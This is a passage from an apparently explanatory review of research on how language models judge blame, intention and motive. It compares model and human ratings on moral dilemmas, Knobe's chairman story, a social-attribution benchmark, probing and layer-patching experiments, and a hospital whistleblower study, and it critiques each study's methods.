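| Avoidability | The harm would have happened anyway | Strong in the same direction for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1 |
| Personal force | The agent harms the victim indirectly | Same direction for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 only |
| Causal role | The harm is a side effect | No clear effect in any model |
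| Benefit | The agent benefits too | Opposite direction for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, same direction for Claude v1 |
| Point of intervention | The agent acts on the source of the threat | No clear effect, even for GPT-4 |

"No clear effect" is a weak finding here, because the chat models gave only one answer per story. Nie and colleagues had tried asking for ten answers to each of a few stories, but each set of ten was identical. Judging by their figures, they compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect using about 30 stories of one kind and 18 of the other. If a model answers "yes" to half of the stories, chance could easily produce a difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate preference for side effects.

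The result for benefit may arise because many of these dilemmas are addressed to "you", and you will die if you do nothing. Unlike a human reader, who can imagine dying, a language model has no obvious reason to count its own death as a loss. When the researchers read a small sample of explanations, they found that larger models tended to stay passive even when acting would save more people, but would sacrifice themselves. The researchers suggest that we may prefer models to be less self-interested than people.

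Models from the same company could weigh a factor in opposite ways. In the stories about causes, people were more likely to blame an event when it broke a rule than when it was unusual. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-davinci-v2 and GPT-4 shared this tendency, but its GPT-3.5-davinci-v3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned strongly the other way.

The models' judgements also depended on the wording of the prompt. Nie and colleagues put short descriptions of imaginary people before the moral stories and measured how often the model agreed with the human majority. Agreement was 37.1% with "Allen Lee is a really cool guy" and 18.5% with "Paul Brown is an anti-vaccine activist". Changing the prompt also changed how much weight the models gave to who benefits, but hardly changed the weight they gave to avoidability. This is some evidence that these models treated avoidability more consistently than the other factors, though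 the researchers tested this only on GPT-3.5 models that are now obsolete.

### Eight versions of every dilemma

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) avoided the imbalance between factors by using eight versions of every story, one for each combination of three facts: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable ("evitable" in the paper) or inevitable, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it.

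The researchers began with a diagram of causes. When the harm is a means, the action causes the harm, which causes the good outcome. When it is a side effect, the action causes both separately. GPT-4 then filled in a template with six parts: a person, an action, a good outcome, a harm, another cause of the harm that the person could prevent, and an outside cause that nobody could prevent. They joined these parts into stories, producing 50 scenarios in 400 versions.

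One scenario is about Noor, an architect. Renovating a park will improve its facilities but temporarily close a place that residents love.

| | Noor causes the harm | Noor does not prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | Noor renovates the park. It would otherwise have stayed open. | A colleague renovates the park. Noor could have kept it open by stopping the colleague. |
| Inevitable | Noor renovates the park. Construction ordered by the city would have closed it anyway. | A colleague renovates the park. Stopping the colleague would not have kept it open, because of the city's order. |

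Each of these four versions comes in two forms, one in which the harm is a means and one in which it is a side effect. GPT-4 could not reliably tell the two apart when it wrote both at once, so the researchers had it write them separately and supervised this stage themselves. The story about Noor is still a doubtful example of harm as a means, because the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the park. In the demolition story, hitting the teenager prevents the explosion.

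The researchers tested ten of the scenarios. They first asked 80 people to rate the good and bad outcomes, to make sure the two were reasonably balanced. They kept only the versions with mild harms and mild benefits, because earlier work had suggested that a severe harm would mask the effects of everything else. Another 100 people each read 16 stories, two for each combination of facts, and rated whether the action was morally permissible and whether the agent had intended the bad outcome.

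| Comparison | Difference in permissibility | Difference in intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Causing minus not preventing | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, each with a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the statistical model is right. People were less accepting of avoidable harms and of harms used as a means, and they saw more intention in both. Fränken and colleagues describe these effects as rather weak.

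The researchers also report no credible difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent it. This fits the figures for intention, but the interval for permissibility excludes zero. People found causing the harm slightly *more* permissible, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This difference is about as large as the one between means and side effects, which the researchers count as confirmed. It would be more consistent to treat both as small effects that need to be replicated.

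The results for the omission stories may also reflect an unusual kind of omission. In a standard trolley problem, someone who does nothing lets a runaway trolley continue. Noor instead lets a colleague carry out a project, and there are moral reasons not to stop a colleague. Fränken and colleagues suggest that the extra person may have changed how people judged the omission.

### Why the same GPT-4 gave different results

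The researchers gave the same stories to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and collected 20 answers per story from GPT-4 and five from Claude. Both models rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was avoidable or was a means to an end. Neither clearly distinguished causing the harm from not preventing it. The models' permissibility ratings correlated with people's. Their intention ratings correlated less closely, partly because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible one.

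Both this experiment and the one by Nie and colleagues used the June 13, 2023 version of GPT-4, so a change in the model can't explain why it distinguished means from side effects in one and not clearly in the other. The later experiment was better at detecting small differences because it compared versions of the same scenario and averaged repeated ratings. Its harms were also much milder. GPT-4's judgements might depend on causal role when the harm is a park closing for a while, but go against killing in all circumstances, in which case the classic dilemmas wouldn't show the effect.

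The wording of the new stories may also have helped. The template for the versions where the harm is a means includes the phrase "as a means to", which nearly names the condition. A model could have learned that philosophers object to using people as a means, and reacted to the phrase without working out how the harm was connected to the goal. Replacing the phrase with a plain description of events would be an easy way to test this.

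New stories reduce the risk that models are repeating memorised answers. The papers that Nie and colleagues used appeared between 1976 and 2021, so the models had probably been trained on many of the dilemmas, along with discussions of what people say about them. No model could have memorised the answer to a new story about Noor, but it could still have matched the story to a familiar dilemma. GPT-4 was also judging stories that it had written. Claude 2.1 hadn't written them, so its similar results suggest that the effects of avoidability and causal role weren't just GPT-4 responding to its own style. The stories are now public, so later models may have been trained on them, but researchers can use the template to write more.

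### Several people and one bad outcome

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are now several generations old. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models, including Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Social attribution means working out who caused an event and how much responsibility or blame each person bears. The researchers took five dimensions from psychological theories of blame.

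| Dimension | Present when the person |
|---|---|
| Intention | Acted deliberately, whether or not they wanted the result |
| Voluntariness | Acted freely, without orders or strong pressure |
| Foreknowledge | Knew what could happen, or should have foreseen it |
| Controllability | Had the practical means to prevent it |
| Obligation | Had a duty to prevent it |

Under these definitions, a person who deliberately orders a dish with peanuts for a friend has "intention" even if they have never heard of the friend's allergy. "Foreknowledge" includes both people who knew the risk and people who could and should have known it, two groups that the kidney study treated separately.

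Most of the stories involve several people. In one, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows takes part in the strike, which injures the workers. The general acted deliberately but did not know about the workers, the platoon leader knew and had a choice, and the soldier knew but was under orders. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame separately, as "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

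The invented stories follow 11 templates, covering car accidents, food allergies, laboratory injuries and similar events. Yu and colleagues varied the wording and avoided naming the dimensions, which makes it harder for a model to respond to a label. They also took 864 real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.4-mini shortened these posts and removed irrelevant details, which makes the cases easier to judge because the relevant facts are easier to find.

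Two psychologists independently rated every case in English and Chinese. They gave the same answer to 86.8% of the questions, and the researchers kept only those 7,639. The human standard is therefore two experts' shared opinion on the clearer cases.

Grok 4.3 agreed with the experts most often, on 58% of questions averaged across responsibility and blame. GPT-5-mini did best on responsibility, at 57%, and Grok 4.3 did best on blame, at 60%. A program that always answered "high" would score about 43% on responsibility and 32% on blame. The average model scored 43% on responsibility, no better than that program, although the 32 models included some very small ones.

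These scores probably understate how closely the models agree with the experts. The experts received written definitions of all four levels and practised on a pilot set, while the models were given only the names of the levels. A model could assign more blame to the platoon leader than to the soldier, as the experts did, but use "medium" where they used "high".

Yu and colleagues therefore also checked whether models ranked the people in each story in the same order as the experts. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order every time. Grok 4.3 reached 0.70 for blame and 0.55 for responsibility. Its responsibility score was 0.67 when the people had no special relationship, but 0.32 when one commanded another and 0.23 when one supervised another. Models seem worse at dividing responsibility between the person who made a mistake and the person who should have been watching. The experts also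 disagreed with each other more often in such cases.

Asking models to reason step by step raised average agreement from 40.5% to 43.1%, while asking them to consider the five dimensions by name raised it only to 41.9%. Gu and colleagues found that drawing a model's attention to what a character knew could greatly improve its judgement, but a general reminder of the relevant factors evidently helps much less.

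### Accidents and failed attempts

In all of these experiments, the harm either happens or will happen if the agent acts, so none includes a failed attempt to hurt someone. The experiments therefore can't show whether current models blame failed attempts more than accidents, as Young and Saxe's participants did, or whether the models give any weight to the outcome itself.

The benchmark offers some evidence about accidents. Yu and colleagues report how often models agreed with the experts, separating questions about people who could have foreseen the harm from questions about people who could not. People in the second group, like Grace with her friend's coffee, caused harm by accident and are blameless. The table shows the percentage of questions on which five of the models agreed with the experts.

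| Model | Blame, foreseeable | Blame, unforeseeable | Responsibility, foreseeable | Responsibility, unforeseeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 61 | 59 | 63 | 48 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 58 | 58 | 63 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56 | 51 | 63 | 41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62 | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 | 47 |

The five models are about equally good at judging blame when the harm was foreseeable, but they differ widely when it was not. An overall score would not show most of this difference. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both agree with the experts on blame around 54% of the time overall, but Gemini does better on unforeseeable harms and Kimi on foreseeable ones.

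All five models also do worse at judging responsibility when the person could not have foreseen the harm. This may partly be because cases of foreseeable harm have more obvious answers. It could also reflect the disagreement in the kidney study, where people, unlike models, held patients responsible for their habits whether or not the patients knew the risk.

These percentages don't show which way the models erred. A model that excuses everyone who was unaware and a model that excuses nobody could have the same score. Since the models chose from ordered levels, the researchers could calculate whether each one was harsher or more lenient than the experts. If GPT-5-mini was more lenient about unforeseeable harms, that would support the kidney study's results, but if it was harsher, it would look more like the models that called it unreasonable to buy the mouldy crisps.

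Testing failed attempts would require new stories. In one of the benchmark's templates, a student carelessly scalds a classmate with molten metal. Researchers could vary whether the student expects the metal to reach the classmate and whether the classmate steps away in time. If they asked models to rate both blame and wrongness, they could check whether models treat the two differently, as Cushman's participants did.

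### Looking for the dimensions inside the models

A model can give the same verdict as an expert for different reasons, so Yu and colleagues also examined the internal workings of five small models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, as it processes text. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model gave its verdict and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect from it whether a dimension was present. For the invented stories, they trained the probe on seven types of event and tested it on an eighth, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar setting.

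In the three larger models, the probes were right nearly 90% of the time for intention and obligation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were less accurate for foreknowledge, especially in the two smallest models. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels performed at chance, as expected. In the larger models, the real probes also mostly did better than a classifier that saw only the letters in the story.

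A fact can be present in the hidden state without affecting the verdict. To test this, the researchers changed the hidden state slightly in the direction the probe associated with, say, more intention, and checked whether the model then assigned more blame. They also tried the reverse. More than half of the verdicts had to move in the expected direction, and more had to do so than after a random change of the same size.

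Intention and obligation passed this test in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Foreknowledge passed for both questions in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models. The Qwen result is surprising because, in psychological theories, not having foreseen a harm is an excuse that reduces blame in particular. But the test is strict, so failing it doesn't prove that foreknowledge had no effect on the Qwen models' blame judgements.

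The successes may have another explanation. People who act deliberately usually deserve more blame in these stories, and Yu and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before the model gave its verdict. The probe for intention may therefore have partly detected an upcoming verdict of "high", and pushing the state further in that direction would raise the verdict. They reduced this risk by removing whatever each probe had in common with the other four, but this wouldn't remove every trace of the coming verdict.

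The researchers also trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. These probes were slightly more accurate on average than the later ones (73.8% compared with 71.1%), so the hidden state already contained much of the relevant information. But changing the hidden state at this point affected the final verdict only in some models and layers, most often in the Llama models. The evidence that small models represent these facts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use them to reach a judgement.

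Controllability passed the fewest tests, although avoidability most reliably changed the judgements of the older and much larger models. The two factors are related, but in Noor's case avoidability depends on whether the park would have closed without her, and controllability depends on whether she had the means to keep it open. The new results don't overturn the earlier finding about avoidability, and nobody has yet repeated that comparison on the large models of 2026 in these experiments.

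## Intentions and motives that the story leaves unstated

A story can state exactly what somebody knew and leave readers to infer what that person intended or why they acted. Language models often agree with people about who behaved well in such stories, but they infer different intentions and motives. For example, models judge that a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud has a stronger wish to help others than one who stays silent, while people judge the wish to be equally strong in both.

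### The chairman who doesn't care

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In both, a vice-president proposes a new programme that will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the effect on the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers or benefits as predicted.

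The chairman knows just as much in both stories and has the same goal, but 82% of people said that he intentionally harmed the environment and only 23% said that he intentionally helped it. Another 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill, caring only about capturing it. When he knew that the move would take the soldiers into enemy fire, 77% said he intentionally put them there. When he knew that it would take them out of enemy fire, 30% said he intentionally took them out of it.

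In a later paper, *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe defines a side effect as an outcome that the agent knows will follow but does not act to bring about. Philosophers disagreed about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. In 1997, Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to produce it. But people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, even though he was not trying to, so Knobe decided that this conclusion was too hasty.

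Knobe suggests that the asymmetry comes from blame and praise. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in the two experiments rated blame at 4.8 on average when the side effect was bad, and praise at 1.4 when it was good. Those who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation cannot show which judgement came first, since people may also blame the chairman more because they think he acted intentionally.

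Readers may also learn more from the chairman's indifference when the programme harms the environment than when it helps. Someone who cared about the environment would have had a reason to reject the harmful programme, so by approving it the chairman shows he will accept the damage. Almost anyone would approve a programme that made money and helped the environment, so his approval of that one reveals very little about him. If readers reason like this, they are responding to a relevant difference between the stories, and it would be wrong to call the side-effect effect a bias.

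Machery (2008) argues in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* that philosophers have overstated the importance of these findings. They have no agreed theory of what it takes to understand a concept, so they cannot tell whether people's answers reveal what "intentional" means or something else about how people answer. The same doubt applies to models. A model that reproduces the asymmetry uses the word as people do, but it may not judge the chairman as they do.

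### GPT-3.5 and the last option on the list

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) reports an early attempt to repeat the experiment with a language model. The researchers gave each of the chairman's stories 520 times to a now outdated version of GPT-3.5, which gave almost identical answers every time. They analysed how much blame or praise the chairman deserved on a seven-point scale, so their result does not show how the model judged his intention.

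All 520 answers to the harmful version gave the chairman "a lot of blame", the highest rating. In the helpful version, 99.2% of answers gave "a lot of praise". People's answers vary much more. In Many Labs 2, a large replication project, about 4,000 people answered the same question about the harmful version, and 49% chose the highest level of blame. Park and colleagues call the model's uniformity the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered a matter of opinion as if there were one right answer.

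The researchers then listed the answer options in reverse order. The following averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, come from the percentages they published.

| Order of the options | Blame for the harm | Praise for the benefit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From none to a lot | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| From a lot to none | 6.6 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

GPT-3.5 assigned heavy blame regardless of the order of the answer options, but its answer about praise was nearly always the last option listed. Knobe's participants, using a scale of the same length, gave 3.4 points more blame than praise. Depending on the order of the options, a researcher could have concluded that GPT-3.5 lacked this human asymmetry or that it had an exaggerated version of it.

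### A replication with newer models

Newer models do show the side-effect effect. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 well-known psychology experiments for language models to take part in, and tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. For Knobe's experiment, they used both pairs of stories, asked whether the side effect was intentional, and collected as many answers as Knobe had participants.

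They scored each model by the probability that its answers and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. If the effect exists with probability *p* according to the human data and *q* according to the model's data, the score is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). An adjustment gives a model a score near zero if it shows a strong effect in the wrong direction.

In a closer check, four models averaged 0.968 on Knobe's experiment but only 0.352 on an experiment about trusting a stranger with money. Single models averaged about 0.40 across all 12 experiments. The side-effect effect is therefore one of the easier human results for models to reproduce.

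This score of 0.968 is a poor measure of the effect's size, because it is compatible with a weaker effect than people show or a much stronger one. Of the 39 people who read each version of the chairman's story, about 32 called the harm intentional and 9 called the benefit intentional, a gap of 59 percentage points. By the researchers' formula, a model with 27 and 12 such answers, a gap of 38 points, would score 0.97 on this comparison. A model with 39 and 0, a gap of 100 points, would score almost exactly 1.

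Liu, Shang and colleagues also tested whether the models were just repeating a famous result. The score fell to 0.924 when the researchers rewrote the sentences, and to 0.916 when they replaced names with general descriptions. They also asked two models to name the source of the stories. DeepSeek V3.2 did so every time and GPT-OSS-120b only 5% of the time, but both reproduced the effect almost perfectly.

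A model can evidently answer as Knobe's participants did without naming his paper, but this doesn't show that training on the stories made no difference. Philosophers and psychologists have written a great deal about this chairman, and a model could have learned the usual answer from their discussions without being able to identify the original author.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared the same models before and after fine-tuning to find out when the side-effect effect appears.

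The researchers used 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths. The researchers collected 283 answers to each story from each version of each model.

| Model | Harm, pretrained | Benefit, pretrained | Gap | Harm, fine-tuned | Benefit, fine-tuned | Gap |
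|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, followed the same pattern. Neither showed a gap in the expected direction before fine-tuning, but afterwards they showed gaps of 1.70 and 3.08 respectively.

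In an earlier study, people rated how intentional side effects were, giving harmful ones an average of 7.62 and helpful ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15. Only 22 people took part, and they rated 20 of the 80 stories, so these averages are rough. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that language models often amplify human biases. That is true of the two larger Gemma models, but the gap in the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models was only about half the human gap. The Llama and Mistral models rated harms slightly higher than people did and benefits about two points higher. They seem to treat anything that Bill knowingly caused as fairly intentional, good or bad.

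The effect is nearly absent before fine-tuning, which is puzzling because most pretraining text was written by people who presumably share the asymmetry. The researchers suggest that during pretraining the model learns patterns in how people write but doesn't learn to judge consistently, and that fine-tuning then strengthens a weak asymmetry that was already there.

A simpler explanation is that the pretrained models, which have not learned to answer questions, may have continued the prompt with more or less arbitrary numbers. If their answers hardly depended on the story, they would not show the side-effect effect or any other effect of its content. The size of the variation fits this explanation. The averages of the three main pretrained models varied by about 0.6 points from run to run, and averages of 40 numbers picked at random from 0 to 10 would typically vary by about 0.5 points.

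It would help to settle this if pretrained models were also asked a control question, whether Bill *knew* that the gadget would kill babies, in one story where he knew and another where he did not. If a model gave a high rating for the first story and a low one for the second, the lack of difference between its ratings for harm and benefit would be informative. If it gave about 5 for both, the experiment would show mainly that fine-tuning teaches models to use a rating scale.

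### Replacing part of the fine-tuned model's processing

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for where in the models the effect arises by comparing hidden states for harmful and helpful stories. In the fine-tuned models, these states differed most in the middle and later layers. This is only a starting point, since any model that understands the stories has to represent killing babies differently from helping them.

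The researchers then tried an intervention called layer patching. They gave the same story to the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state at one layer with the pretrained model's, and ran the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. They repeated this for each layer. At the most effective layer, the gap between harm and benefit fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B.

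The researchers conclude that the bias sits in a small set of layers and that changing one critical layer can remove it. But the fine-tuning changes that cause the bias could be spread over many earlier layers, because the hidden state at a given layer contains the results of all the layers before it. When the researchers patched Mistral at layer 15, the computation up to that point came from the pretrained model and only the rest came from the fine-tuned model. The result shows that the fine-tuned model's later layers don't produce the effect when they start from the pretrained model's hidden state.

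The researchers could test one layer alone by giving the fine-tuned model the pretrained version of that layer and leaving every other layer unchanged. The patched models' actual ratings would also help, because the gap is zero whether a model calls both harms and benefits intentional, calls neither intentional, or goes back to picking numbers arbitrarily.

Their check for side effects suggests that patching undoes much of the fine-tuning. They report that performance on four standard tests fell by only about 1% on average, but this average combines gains and losses. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fine-tuning had raised Mistral's score from 42.6% to 55.9%. Patching lowered it to 46.1%, removing about three quarters of the improvement. Llama kept most of its improvement on that test but lost about four fifths of its improvement on MMLU, a test of general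 knowledge.

There is therefore good evidence that fine-tuned models show the side-effect effect, but poor evidence that it is located in a particular layer. The experiment also does not identify which part of fine-tuning produces the effect. Developers typically fine-tune a model first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers, and Raimondi and colleagues leave it to later work to test the two stages separately.

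### Why did Dr Bauer report the fraud?

The chairman says what he cares about, but in many real cases nobody knows why a person acted, and observers have to guess. In September 2026, Wu and Dreher studied a case like this in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, using a story about a hospital.

A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In one version Dr Bauer tells nobody, and in the others Dr Bauer informs the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. No version gives a reason for Dr Bauer's choice.

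Each respondent read one version and rated statements about Dr Bauer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Twelve statements were about four possible motives: following a moral duty, helping others, gaining a personal advantage and harming others. Another 16 were about moral character, such as whether Dr Bauer was honest, kind or loyal.

The human ratings came from two samples of 125 and 742 people in an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues. Wu and Dreher compared these ratings with answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b, all released in 2024 or 2025. They collected 200 answers from each model for every version of the story. The prompt asked the model to answer as a German of a particular age and gender who either was or was not a student.

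The table shows how average ratings changed from the silent Dr Bauer to the three who reported the fraud. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
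| Personal advantage | −0.80 | −0.73 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Harming others | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

Reporting the fraud raised both people's and models' ratings of Dr Bauer's character and sense of duty. It also raised the models' ratings of Dr Bauer's wish to help others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, but did not change people's. People rated Dr Bauer as more hostile for reporting the fraud, while three of the five models gave slightly lower hostility ratings. The larger human sample shows the same pattern, with the rating for helping others falling by about 0.1 points and the rating for hostility rising by about 0.8.

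Part of the disagreement may come from the word "others". A doctor who says nothing protects Dr Schmitt, while one who reports the fraud protects the insurer and the people who pay for it. People gave the silent doctor 3.24 for wanting to help others, close to the middle of the scale, so some of them may have been thinking of loyalty to a colleague. GPT-4o gave the silent doctor 2.27 and gpt-oss-120b gave 1.75, perhaps because they did not count a colleague among the "others". Asking separately about helping Dr Schmitt and helping patients would show whether the models have a more favourable view of whistleblowers or only understood the statement more narrowly.

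### Going to the newspaper

The average over three kinds of report hides a large difference between them. People hardly suspected hostility when Dr Bauer went to the hospital's own compliance department, but they did when Dr Bauer went to a newspaper. The next table uses Wu and Dreher's published averages to compare the newspaper version with the silent one.

| | Moral character | Helping others | Harming others |
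|---|---|---|---|
| People, smaller sample | +0.68 | −0.44 | +1.62 |
| People, larger sample | +0.19 | −0.50 | +1.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.90 | +1.69 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o | +1.98 | +2.52 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.76 | +2.16 | +1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.73 | +1.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.36 | +3.41 | −0.17 |

DeepSeek, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b barely distinguished between a doctor who quietly reports fraud to the hospital and one who takes the story to the national press. They seem to have followed a simple rule that exposing fraud is good. People might think that someone who goes straight to a newspaper wants to humiliate Dr Schmitt, or that the hospital deserved a chance to deal with the matter first. Gemini and Llama found the newspaper version more hostile, though less so than people did.

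The difference also affects the overall verdict. The larger human sample rated the character of a doctor who went to the newspaper as scarcely better than that of one who did nothing. GPT-4o, Gemini and gpt-oss-120b rated the same doctor about two points better. Models and people therefore agree on character mainly when the report goes through official channels. Someone who used one of these models to predict the public's reaction to a leak would probably expect far too much sympathy.

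Llama, the smallest model, gave the motive ratings closest to people's in this comparison, but it rated the silent doctor's character 4.09, compared with 2.70 from people. It even leaned towards agreeing that the silent doctor wanted to do the right thing.

### Does suspected hostility count against the doctor?

Wu and Dreher also found that, among people, each extra point for hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, after controlling for the other motives, the version of the story and the sample. In most of the models, the difference in character rating ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher. The link was significantly weaker than in people for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the comparison fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.051).

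The models gave more answers than there were people, so the researchers repeated the analysis 300 times with samples of equal size. The difference remained significant in over 99% of the repeats for DeepSeek and gpt-oss-120b, 75% for Llama and 59% for GPT-4o. The results for Gemini are hard to reconcile. The difference just missed significance in the full data, was significant in nearly all of the smaller samples, and was far from significant (*p* = 0.71) when the researchers left out two conditions in which Gemini had given the same duty rating every time.

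The comparison has a deeper problem, because the ratings vary for different reasons in people and in models. People who suspect that Dr Bauer is hostile rate Dr Bauer's character lower than people who don't. A model's answers to the same version of a story differ mostly because of randomness in how it generates text, since the imaginary respondent's age and student status had little effect. There is therefore no strong reason to expect an answer that rates hostility 2 instead of 1 to give a lower character rating as well. The models also rarely gave high ratings for hostility, which makes any link between the two ratings harder to measure.

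A model that shows a weak link in these data might still respond to hostility if the story stated it. Models have responded to intentions in stories that vary them directly, so they may well do the same with motives. Researchers could add a sentence saying that Dr Bauer had wanted to ruin Dr Schmitt for years, then compare how much models' and people's character ratings shift between conditions. If the shifts were similar, the models would differ from people mainly in which motives they assume. If the models' ratings barely moved, they would also differ in how much motives affect their ratings.

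### Two versions of the story and two groups of people

The human samples read slightly different texts. The smaller sample read a first-hand version, in which the fraud had recently happened in the reader's own team. The larger sample read a second-hand version, in which the reader had heard about the fraud some time afterwards. People who read the second-hand version rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower. When the five models received both versions, their average ratings for duty changed by less than 0.1 points.

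The study cannot show that people care about how they learned of an event and models do not, because its two groups of readers differed in other ways. The first-hand readers came from a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website, and the second-hand readers came from an online panel. The average age was 34 among first-hand readers and 49 among second-hand readers, and 30% of the first-hand readers were students, compared with 6% of the second-hand readers. Any of these differences could explain the 0.34 points, and Wu and Dreher say they cannot separate them.

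The models received the wording and a matching mix of ages, genders and student status, so they could reproduce a difference caused by any of these, but not one caused by something the prompt left out, such as an interest in psychology. To find out whether the wording matters to people, researchers would need to recruit one group and randomly assign its members to the two versions.

The models' averages also hide some changes. In the newspaper version, Llama's rating for hostility fell from 2.63 in the first-hand story to 1.80 in the second-hand one. Its rating for duty rose from 4.89 to 5.41, while people's fell by 0.59 points. Llama therefore responded to the change of wording in this condition, but in the opposite direction from the human samples.

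### High correlations between different ratings

Studies that compare only overall moral ratings would miss most of these disagreements. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's, which *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) calls striking. A correlation can be this high even when the model's differences between conditions don't match people's, so Matthew Grizzard and colleagues looked at the ratings themselves.

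Grizzard and colleagues compared the average ratings of 940 people with those of GPT-4o and an older GPT-3.5 model on 60 good, bad and neutral situations. Wu and Dreher describe the correlation as almost perfect. But Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a summary from Grizzard's university, reports clear differences from people in 52 of the 60 situations. Compared with people, the models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better and bad actions as worse.

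The models also used few distinct ratings. Across the 60 situations, one gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected, because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere on a scale and a single answer usually can't. But it makes experiments that change one fact harder to interpret. If a model gives the same score before and after the change, the fact may have no effect on its judgement, or the effect may be too small to reach the next score the model normally uses.

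Rescaling a model's ratings can correct for answers that are generally too high or too extreme, but it cannot correct the ratings of motives in the whistleblower study. GPT-4o rated helping others 2.60 points higher as a motive when Dr Bauer reported the fraud, while people's ratings did not change. Shrinking GPT-4o's scale enough to remove that rise would also remove every other difference between its ratings.

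Wu and Dreher had originally used another measure of similarity, Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are exactly proportional. With the first-hand story, the five models' scores were high, between 0.943 and 0.956, but lower than the 0.964 that a respondent would have scored by answering 3.5 to every question.

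## Added circumstances compared with changed wording

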